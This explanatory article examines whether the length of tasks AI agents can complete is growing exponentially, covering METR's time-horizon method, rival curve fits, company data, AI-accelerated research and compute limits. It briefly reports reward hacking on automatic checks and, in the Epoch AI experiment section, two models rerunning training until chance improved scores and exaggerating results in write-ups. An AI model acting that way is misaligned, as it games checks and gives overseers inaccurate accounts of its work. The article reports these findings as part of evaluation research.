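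METR's seven-month doubling time would require the error per step to halve every seven months. At recent rates of progress, the reducible loss of language models halves only about every 18 months. Step errors could fall that much faster than the loss because developers also train models directly on multi-step tasks.

### Tests of the chain

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested the argument in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* by giving language models a dictionary that paired words with whole numbers. In each turn they named some of the words, and the model had to look up the numbers and add them to a running total. Because the researchers supplied both the facts and the plan, mistakes would come from poor execution rather than missing knowledge. Larger models kept the total right for many more turns than small models, even when the small models were almost perfect on the first turn.

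However, the success rate per turn fell as the task went on, partly because the models' earlier mistakes made later ones more likely. When the researchers planted more wrong answers in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors later. Making the models larger didn't remove this effect, but letting them reason before answering largely did. With reasoning, GPT-5 could carry out more than 1,000 steps in a single turn.

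Ord proposed a similar model in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) that uses human working time instead of steps. If an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, it completes a task of length t with probability 2^(−t/T), where T is its 50% time horizon. An agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 25% of two-hour tasks, 80% of 19-minute tasks, 90% of 9-minute tasks and 99% of 52-second tasks.

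Ord found that this model fitted METR's results for AI agents fairly well, but the fit isn't exact. METR put Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon at 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at 15 minutes, while the model predicts an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. Differences between tasks could explain the gap. If failure rates vary between tasks as learning speeds do in the simplest case of Murre and Chessa's model, the success rate is 1/(1 + t/T), and the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, or about 15 minutes here. Results from one AI system can't establish this explanation. The growth argument would still hold if it were correct, because halving every failure rate would still double both horizons.

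If an agent's errors are correlated, its accuracy on each step may not determine how long a task it can complete at all. For example, an agent that fully understands half of all tasks and misunderstands the rest would succeed half the time at every length. Longer tasks may also contain harder steps, so making an agent more reliable on the steps in shorter tasks wouldn't be enough for it to complete longer ones.

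Self-correction has the opposite effect to the error build-up that Sinha and co-authors observed. If an agent errs on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten mistakes, its effective error rate is 0.1%. The length of task it can complete half the time then rises from 69 steps to 693, even though its first attempts are no better. People's success rates fell more slowly with task length than they would at a constant failure rate, and Ord suggested that people may be better at repairing earlier mistakes.

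An error floor eventually stops the growth. If 0.1% of steps always fail and the other errors start at 1.6% and halve every year, the length rises from 40 steps to 77, 138, 231, 346 and 462 over the next five years, but never passes 693. The curve is almost exactly logistic because the length, like the worker's speed, is the inverse of a quantity that decays exponentially towards a floor.

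## Whether the length of tasks AI can do is growing exponentially

The best-known evidence for exponential progress in AI is a chart by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. It plots the length of tasks that leading models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people, against the models' release dates. Zhengdong Wang, an engineer at Google DeepMind, called METR's work "many people's first introduction" to the idea that AI will matter a great deal, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

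### From timed experts to a trend line

METR introduced its method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025). The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A typical task might be to write a function or train a classifier, and a program checks the result.

METR first measures how long each task takes people. It pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the task as quickly as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one expert takes an hour and another takes four, the task counts as two hours long.

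METR then gives a model tools for running code and has it attempt every task six times. It fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(p/(1 − p)) = β(log₂ h − log₂ t)

Here t is the length of a task, p is the probability that the model completes it, and β is how quickly p falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the right-hand side is zero and p is 50%, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which p is 80% on the same curve.

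Claude 3.7 Sonnet's horizons of 59 and 15 minutes fit a curve on which the odds of success halve whenever the task gets twice as long:

| Task length | Odds of success | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 30 minutes | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 1 hour | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 2 hours | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 4 hours | 1 to 4 | 20% |

Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each record-setting model's 50% horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) point out in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that the earlier steps don't use release dates. The method therefore doesn't build in exponential growth.

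A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. When models succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page of results. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance of success on every two-hour task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had results that varied between attempts on the rest.

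### Three estimates of the doubling time

The seven-month doubling time in the March 2025 paper covers models released since 2019. GPT-2, released that year, had a horizon of two seconds, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had one of about an hour. METR found that an exponential fitted the data much better than a straight line in hours or a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the chart in January 2026. It increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31. It also removed or corrected tasks that were confusing, wrongly scored or easy to cheat on.

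| Tasks | Models released | Doubling time (confidence interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 170 | 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 3.6× |
| Original 170 | since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 4.6× |
| Revised 228 | since 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9× |
| Original 170 | since 2024 | 109 days | 10× |
| Revised 228 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |

Most of the drop in doubling time from 165 to 131 days came from the change of tasks rather than from better models. On the new tasks, the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. Lower early points and higher late ones make the trend line steeper, which shortens the doubling time. METR thinks the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The measured doubling time therefore depends on the choice of tasks as well as on the models.

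The latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), added tasks that would take people much longer than those in the earlier sets, and others that are more open-ended. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year.

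### How far to trust the hours

METR had human timings for only five of the 31 longest tasks in the January 2026 set and relied on estimates for the rest. Nguyen and Fithian count 29% of all the tasks as lacking valid timings. Most human times in the November set are also estimates, according to Faisal.

These gaps affect the horizons more than the doubling time. Doubling every horizon, for example, would leave the doubling time unchanged. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertain timings, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and they rose by 28% to 47% when the analysis accounted for people's failed attempts.

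An error in the recorded task times that grows with task length would change the slope of the trend. For example, if METR's best experts tended to do the hardest tasks, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest, and the chart would understate recent growth. ErnestScribbler couldn't test this without more data from METR.

Estimates for the newest models are also very uncertain because those models solve nearly all the test tasks. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the test set had 19 software tasks longer than eight hours and that the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures, the data hardly limit how high the horizon could be. The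 interval covers 3.6 doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the revised pace.

The long-run trend holds despite this uncertainty. The horizon grew from two seconds for GPT-2 in February 2019 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling every 5.8 months on average. Replacing the 12-hour estimate with 5.3 hours gives a doubling time of 6.4 months, and replacing it with 66 hours gives 5.0 months. But the data are little help in telling whether growth sped up or slowed down in early 2026. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

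Some recorded successes may also be false. A model can pass an automatic check by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, which several people then review. A solution that passes without reward hacking can still be unusable. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026) reports that software maintainers rejected half of the code changes that had passed the tests in SWE-bench, a separate programming benchmark, because of poor quality or broken conventions.

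If one in ten recorded successes were really a failure, at every task length, a model with measured horizons of 60 minutes at 50% success and 15 minutes at 80% would have true horizons of 48 and 7.5 minutes. The doubling time would stay the same unless the share of false successes changed between generations of models.

Even when task lengths are measured accurately, a tenfold increase in length may not always add the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of the 228 tasks was for AI, based on which of 26 models solved it. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where tasks of different lengths were about equally hard. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains.

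They don't dispute the exponential trend in METR's chart, but when they estimated each model's ability directly and rescaled the results, the numbers were almost identical to the logarithms of METR's horizons. These estimates matched METR's more closely than their own improved time horizons did. METR's chart may therefore show ability rising in a nearly straight line on an arbitrary scale, which becomes an exponential when converted into hours. The Epoch index can also turn a straight line into an exponential in this way.

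Cotra doubts that human time is the right measure for very long tasks. One person usually has to debug a failing test, but a team can split up a month-long project. A year of software work may be little more than many shorter tasks in a row. METR doesn't count clearly separate problems as one long task, so 1,000 one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. But most large projects are only partly separable.

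If large projects could be split perfectly into smaller tasks, a model that could reliably do 80-hour tasks could make progress on projects of any size, and its time horizon would become almost meaningless. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing up a six-month project might take two months. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed instead measuring how long a large team would need.

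### The S-curve alternative

METR's straight line could also be the early part of an S-curve. In February 2026, Ge and colleagues published an S-curve fitted to models released up to November 2025. Its inflection point is 6 June 2025, so if this curve is right, growth began to slow then.

They also offered an explanation for why progress had looked exponential until then. In their model, the horizon is

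h = γ₁·b·(1 + γ₂·r)

where b is the ability of the base model, r the contribution of reasoning training, and γ₁ and γ₂ are constants. Both b and r follow S-curves over time, and r counts only for reasoning models. The fitted inflection points were 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning. As base models began to level off, reasoning kept the total rising. A further breakthrough would have to take over from reasoning in the same way to keep growth exponential.

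Ge and colleagues compared the curves by their mean squared errors:

| Curve | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Base and reasoning, both S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Base and reasoning, both exponential | 2,875 |

The square roots are 5 minutes for the single S-curve and 18 minutes for METR's exponential. The unit must be minutes, since the longest horizon was under three hours. Measuring errors in minutes gives almost all the weight to the newest models, so the smaller error doesn't make the S-curve a clear winner. Missing the longest horizon, 173 minutes, by 10% adds about 270,000 times as much squared error as giving GPT-2 a horizon of four seconds instead of two. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, where doubling GPT-2's horizon counts about 50 times as much as the 10% miss.

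Logarithms suit these data better because the uncertainty grows with the horizon. METR's interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the model with the 173-minute horizon, ran from 81 to 411 minutes. Such points are too uncertain to justify a curve that fits them with a typical error of five minutes. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair because they fitted the curves in different ways.

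The error of 2,875 isn't evidence against exponential growth either. Setting γ₂ close to zero turns the double exponential into a single one, so this family of curves includes METR's, which had an error of 340. The 2,875 is so high because the curve's constants were chosen to predict success on individual tasks rather than to minimise this error.

Newer models provide a better test. The record-setting models on either side of the single S-curve's inflection point in June 2025 were o3, at 94 minutes, and Grok 4, at 109 minutes. An S-curve is at half its ceiling at the inflection point, so this one should level off at three to four hours. The next table compares this prediction with two exponentials that start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour in February 2025.

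| Forecast or result | February 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Single S-curve | under 4 hours | under 4 hours |
| Doubling every seven months | 3 hours | 8 hours |
| Doubling every 131 days | 6 hours | 29 hours |
| METR's estimate | 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | about a working week |

The single S-curve failed within weeks of its publication. The change of tasks doesn't explain the failure, because raising the curve's ceiling by 55%, as much as the new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon, brings it to only about five hours. The original exponential also failed, because the horizon grew much faster than it predicted. The 131-day trend has done best, though METR fitted it later and the November figure comes from a different set of tasks.

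The forecast from the model with separate curves for base ability and reasoning stayed close to METR's original trend for longer, until July 2026, when that trend gives a horizon of about six hours. A logistic curve can at most double after its inflection point, so reasoning could then have raised the horizon to roughly 12 hours, less than a third of a working week, plus any small remaining gains from base models.

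Ge and colleagues prove their theorem for a simplified version of the model, in which growth slows each time one of the S-curves levels off. With three equal curves, the total grows at first as e^(3x), where x is time, then as e^(2x), then as e^x. But the measured doubling times have become shorter. The full model, in which reasoning starts late and has its own growth rate, can allow for this.

These failures are evidence against particular ceilings, but they don't show that growth will continue. A series of overlapping S-curves can look exponential as long as new methods keep arriving. METR rejects the logistic curve because its data show no slowdown and because tiny changes in the early points can produce very different ceilings. This sensitivity is a good reason not to trust a fitted ceiling, but it also means the data can't rule one out.

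### Tasks that need judgement

METR's trend describes work that a program can check, which is also the work that suits reinforcement learning. For the November update, METR added tasks without clear-cut answers. In one, models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

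A year earlier, every model's evaluation designs had been "clearly below the bar", but Faisal reports that METR rated those of Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar". This apparent progress doesn't give a doubling time, because nobody knows how far apart the grades are. The set also has few tasks of this kind. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the new tests and told reporters that the weak results were unsurprising.

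An agent that can complete a week of well-specified programming may therefore be unable to choose what to program. Researchers have not yet measured whether the ability to choose well is growing exponentially.

### Work inside OpenAI and Google

Better evidence on ordinary work comes from the companies that build the models. In a November 2026 blog post, OpenAI reported that its models do worse on the tasks its employees give them than on the easier, checkable tasks in METR's original set. Google published figures on its internal work in a model card, a document describing a model and its test results, for Gemini 4 Argon.

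Naam used both sources to argue that METR's chart is misleading about AI's abilities. According to Faisal's summary of Naam's figures, the horizon at an 80% success rate was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Naam compared these figures with horizons calculated from the Epoch index for matching models, which gave ratios of 41 and 33. For *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast progress, the ratios were 114 and 111.

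Naam also calculated an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models of 1 September 2026. This is 177 times Google's figure and 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which works out at 12 minutes.

The figure of 26.7 hours comes from converting the Epoch index into time horizons. METR didn't measure it, and METR's own measurements had already become unreliable at 16 hours. Critics replying to Naam similarly said that the index might not be the right measure. Others suggested that Anthropic, which has published less detailed internal data, might be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Such a lead could help explain the ratios of 177 and 133, which use the best models from any company, but not the ratios of 41 and 33, which compare like with like.

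A further objection was that some of the companies' tasks might be impossible. This could matter a great deal at an 80% success rate. Take a model with a 50% horizon of one hour on tasks that can be done, and the same curve as Claude 3.7 Sonnet:

| Share of impossible tasks | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 10% | 48 minutes | 7.5 minutes |
| 15% | 42 minutes | 3.8 minutes |
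| 19% | 37 minutes | 45 seconds |

If 20% of the tasks were impossible, the model wouldn't have an 80% horizon. A fairly small share of impossible tasks can therefore produce a ratio of 20, even if the model does just as well on the others. The 50% horizon changes much less, so comparing the companies' 50% horizons with METR's would be a good way to test this objection.

METR times people who are new to a task, much like freelance contractors, and says its estimates are probably too long for a professional who already knows the project. Work that takes an employee 15 minutes might take an outsider far longer, so using employees' times would produce shorter time horizons.

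Even so, a large gap would remain likely, and METR expects one. In its March 2025 paper, models did worse on messier tasks. In later work, the models' results dropped substantially when people judged the whole solution instead of relying on automatic checks. METR warns on its page that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do a professional's eight-hour day of work.

Naam found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew slowly between June and October 2026, which matters more for the exponential claim than the size of the gap. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon should have slightly more than doubled in those four months.

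But four months is a short period for measuring a trend. Employees may also give better models harder work, which would hold down the measured success rate even as the models improved. The internal figures are good evidence that today's models manage much shorter tasks in ordinary work than on METR's tests, but much weaker evidence of how fast the tasks they can manage in such work are getting longer.

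### Other kinds of work

METR found similar exponential trends in several fields outside software, but the time horizons themselves differed widely. It expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. A model could therefore have a horizon of hours in one occupation and minutes in another, even if both horizons doubled at the same rate.

A time horizon is useful only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. This holds well for METR's software tasks as a whole. For questions about videos, though, METR found little connection between human time and AI success, and doubted that the measure was sound there. Nguyen and Fithian cite a 2026 study by Mertens and co-authors, who found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

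When success depends only weakly on task length, a small improvement can lengthen the horizon a lot. Suppose a new model has 50% better odds of success on every task. If the odds halve with each doubling of task length, as they did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its horizon is also 50% longer. But if the odds fall by only 10% with each doubling, its horizon is about 14 times as long.

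## Whether the pace is rising or about to fall

An exponential trend has a constant growth rate, but the rate of progress in machine learning could rise or fall. AI systems now do part of the work of AI research, which could make each doubling quicker than the last. However, supplies of money, chips, electricity and data may not grow fast enough to sustain even the present rate.

### When progress speeds up further progress

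Let A be the efficiency of AI algorithms, and suppose it improves at the rate

dA/dt = k·A^m

where k is a constant and m measures how strongly past progress helps further progress. Dividing by A gives the proportional growth rate, k·A^(m−1). If m is 1, this rate never changes and growth is exponential. If m is below 1, the rate falls as A grows, and if m is above 1, it rises. Each doubling takes 2^(1−m) times as long as the one before, which is 1.41 times for m = 0.5 and 0.71 times for m = 1.5.

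The table starts from A = 1, with k set so that A doubles every year when m is 1.

| Year | m = 0.5 | m = 1 | m = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 2 | 2.3 |
| 2 | 2.9 | 4 | 10.6 |
| 2.8 | 3.9 | 7 | 1,140 |
| 5 | 7.5 | 32 | – |

With m = 1.5, each doubling takes so much less time than the last that infinitely many fit into 2.9 years. This is hyperbolic growth. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to bend any such curve into an S-shape long before it reaches infinity, but nobody knows when they will set in.

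The value of m depends on how much research AI can do and how quickly new ideas get harder to find. In an appendix, Whitfill and colleagues add research labour, L, to their model of algorithmic progress:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β)·(E^(1−α)·L^α)^λ

Here E is the compute for experiments and α is the weight of labour. Suppose AI does all the research, its labour grows in proportion to A, and compute stays fixed. Then m is 1 − β + αλ, which exceeds 1 only if α·λ/β does. The rough estimates used for OpenAI, α = 0.67 and λ/β = 0.95, give α·λ/β = 0.64, so growth would be slower than exponential. If compute kept growing exponentially, the feedback would make growth a faster exponential but not a runaway. However, these estimates come from research done mostly by people, and AI labour might grow faster than A.

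### METR's study of Anthropic

The best evidence that this feedback has begun is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data on test results, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't surprise them.

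The main published evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, which includes unreleased models. Since October 2025, scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the data give between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. It was confident that training compute hadn't started growing faster, but thought causes other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025.

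Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said it wanted to protect information that could help its competitors. Bot Mutiny lists key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts among the missing material. The reasons for crediting AI with most of the speed-up are also missing, so readers cannot check the 80% figure. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

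The rise in the index has other possible explanations. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024) that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, while Anthropic's didn't until late 2025. Anthropic may have made the same one-off gain a year later. That could also explain why the figure drops to 1.4 when the comparison includes developers whose progress had already sped up.

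Another commenter, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* with a sudden jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models. The line after the jump was still 1.63 times as steep as the line before it. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump with no lasting change of pace, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out.

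### What a doubled pace implies

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the pace of overall progress takes far more than doubling researchers' speed. Progress comes from both compute and algorithms. If each normally contributes half and compute grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the compute for experiments grows as before, labour must speed up ninefold (three squared).

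This reasoning also magnifies the uncertainty in METR's estimate:

| Overall progress | Algorithmic progress needed | Research labour needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3× | 1.6× | 2.6× |
| 2× | 3× | 9× |
| 3× | 5× | 25× |

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, settles on a labour speed-up of about tenfold, because ideas also get harder to find as research accelerates. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold, though people can easily misjudge how much a tool helps them. Cotra says that if the acceleration keeps compounding, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

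The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, drew similar conclusions. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast, or 80% of a doubling on a logarithmic scale (2^0.8 ≈ 1.74). That is five months ahead of their scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this was under 4% even in their most aggressive forecast.

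They now expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. Their simple extrapolations put this between mid-2027 and mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. These forecasts do little to corroborate one another, because most rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's reports about itself. The forecast dates would also be later if the speed-up came mainly from reasoning training.

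### Whole projects and single experiments

AI can speed up researchers without being able to replace them. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an Epoch AI test of whether models could invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which had never seen the human method, each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments. Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after Epoch AI adjusted for how much it slowed training, apparently by copying older techniques. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

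Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups exaggerated the results. Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data did better but still didn't match it. This is only one task, and Anthropic's researchers have since had access to stronger models, but the result is evidence against forecasts that treat full automation as a small step from here. It is also consistent with METR's finding that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own.

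A lack of compute for experiments could limit even excellent AI researchers. When Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* asked AI researchers about a future with abundant AI labour, most said the main constraint would be the time experiments take to run. One said there was already a backlog. If a project spends half its time waiting for experiments, making everything else instantaneous only doubles its pace. Epoch AI's *The case for multi decade AI timelines* rejects a sudden acceleration because of this bottleneck and a shortage of real-world data.

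Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) finds the objection unconvincing and sees a good chance that progress could accelerate without extra hardware. The disagreement is partly about whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. In Cotra's formula it can, with diminishing returns, so 100 times the labour with the same compute makes algorithms improve ten times as fast. But if every idea needs a long experiment to test it, compute limits how fast algorithms can improve, however much labour is added. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck for the next year, but METR's analysis has been redacted.

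Better choices of experiments would produce more progress from the same compute. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill separately from programming. Models and 24 human experts proposed experiments on eight open-ended problems, such as selecting training data, and the same AI programmer carried them all out. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one H100 chip. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert on each problem (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The efficiency of leading models has doubled every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that.

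However, the models' final scores relative to the experts' have grown at a steady pace, doubling every 14.6 months. Diminishing returns alone can't explain why efficiency sped up and final scores didn't, because if the final score were a fixed power of efficiency, it would have sped up too. The newest models seem to reach roughly expert results much sooner without going much further beyond them. The tasks were designed to be easy to check and to give quick feedback, which research often doesn't.

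### Money, chips, electricity and data

Spending on compute is still growing fast, by fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Three more years at that pace would take Anthropic from nearly $40 billion a year to about $2.5 trillion. *Slowdown After 2028* argues that funding can't sustain the growth in pretraining compute beyond about 2029 unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. If it hasn't, repeating this decade's increase would take until about 2050.

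Investors may slow the growth of compute earlier. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, they will probably increase their investments in steps and check the returns each time. Larger projects also take longer to build, which delays the next increase.

Chips could support the trend until about 2030. Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated in 2024 that there would be enough for a training run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP, with a range from 10^29 to 5 × 10^30. Starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 in July 2025 and growing fivefold a year, the largest run would reach the central estimate in early 2030. But the computing power of the chips sold each quarter is growing only about 2.5-fold a year. If the largest run used 5% of the world's chips, and its length and these growth rates stayed the same, it would need all of them in a little over four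 years. Supply grows unevenly, though, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, a type of AI chip, doubled in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Lengthening training runs can't add to the growth in compute for much longer either. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models has grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense. It expects developers to reach that limit around 2027. Without longer runs, growth in compute would fall from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold unless companies added chips faster. If the power needed for a training run keeps doubling every year, it will grow from one gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, to 16 gigawatts in four years.

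Text would run short at about the same time. At Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per weight, a run of 9 × 10^29 FLOP would need about 1.7 × 10^15 tokens, or about 1,300 trillion words. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion words of unique text and expected that amount to grow 50% by 2030. Images, video and audio might triple the supply, which would be enough in quantity, though much of the material may be of poor quality. Developers can also train models on data that the models generate.

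Earlier predictions of the limit give some reason for caution. In about 2022, Epoch AI gave a 75% weight to a scenario in which compute would keep doubling every six months for only another eight years. It projected that the largest model of 2025 would take about 8 × 10^25 FLOP, with an upper bound of 1.4 × 10^26, but Grok 4 used more than three times that upper bound.

### If compute slows

Whitfill and colleagues estimated how much slower growth in compute would delay models that can complete longer tasks. They compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families and found that the time horizon grew roughly as effective compute to the power of 0.45, so a model with ten times the effective compute can complete tasks about 2.8 times as long. If the number of researchers keeps rising as before, halving the growth of research compute cuts the horizon's growth rate by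 about 45%.

Under OpenAI's spending projections, models would reach a one-month horizon at 80% reliability seven years later than the simple trend implies, compared with four years later at 50%. The delay is longer at 80% because more of the doublings would come after the slowdown. The data also show the returns to compute flattening slightly among the largest models. If that flattening is real, even a one-week horizon at 50% reliability would come seven years late instead of two.

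AI systems have already reached a time horizon of about a working week on METR's tests, so the most pessimistic version has failed. The model also implies that the horizon's growth rate can't rise unless compute grows faster. The recent doubling time of 3.6 months therefore suggests that something else has sped up, though the change of tasks may explain part of the faster growth. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a version of METR's original paper on time horizons, predicted that AI research would be substantially automated once horizons reached tens of hours, and that limits on compute would slow the trend somewhat.

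### Telling the two forces apart

If task lengths keep doubling every 3.6 months, growth is still exponential, though faster than before. To show that feedback has made growth faster than exponential, researchers would need to see the doubling time keep shrinking while compute grew no faster, preferably at several companies and on an unchanged set of tasks. Stronger evidence would be the compute needed for a given result falling at an ever faster rate, along with models matching new human methods in tests like Epoch AI's.

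Weak feedback would be hard to detect. If the time horizon followed the growth equation with m = 1.1 and its next doubling took 3.6 months, it would grow about 23-fold in 14.4 months, compared with 16-fold under a plain exponential. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon, from 5.3 to 66 hours, is far too wide to reveal such a difference.

If limits on inputs slow progress, growth in spending, chip sales and the largest training runs should fall first, and then the doubling time should lengthen. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, halving the growth of compute would lengthen a doubling time of 3.6 months to 7.2, so the horizon would grow about threefold in a year instead of tenfold. If compute growth slowed but the doubling time stayed the same, better algorithms would be making up the difference, possibly with AI's help. Because companies now publish little about their training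 compute, outsiders may notice a change in what models can do before they can identify its cause.
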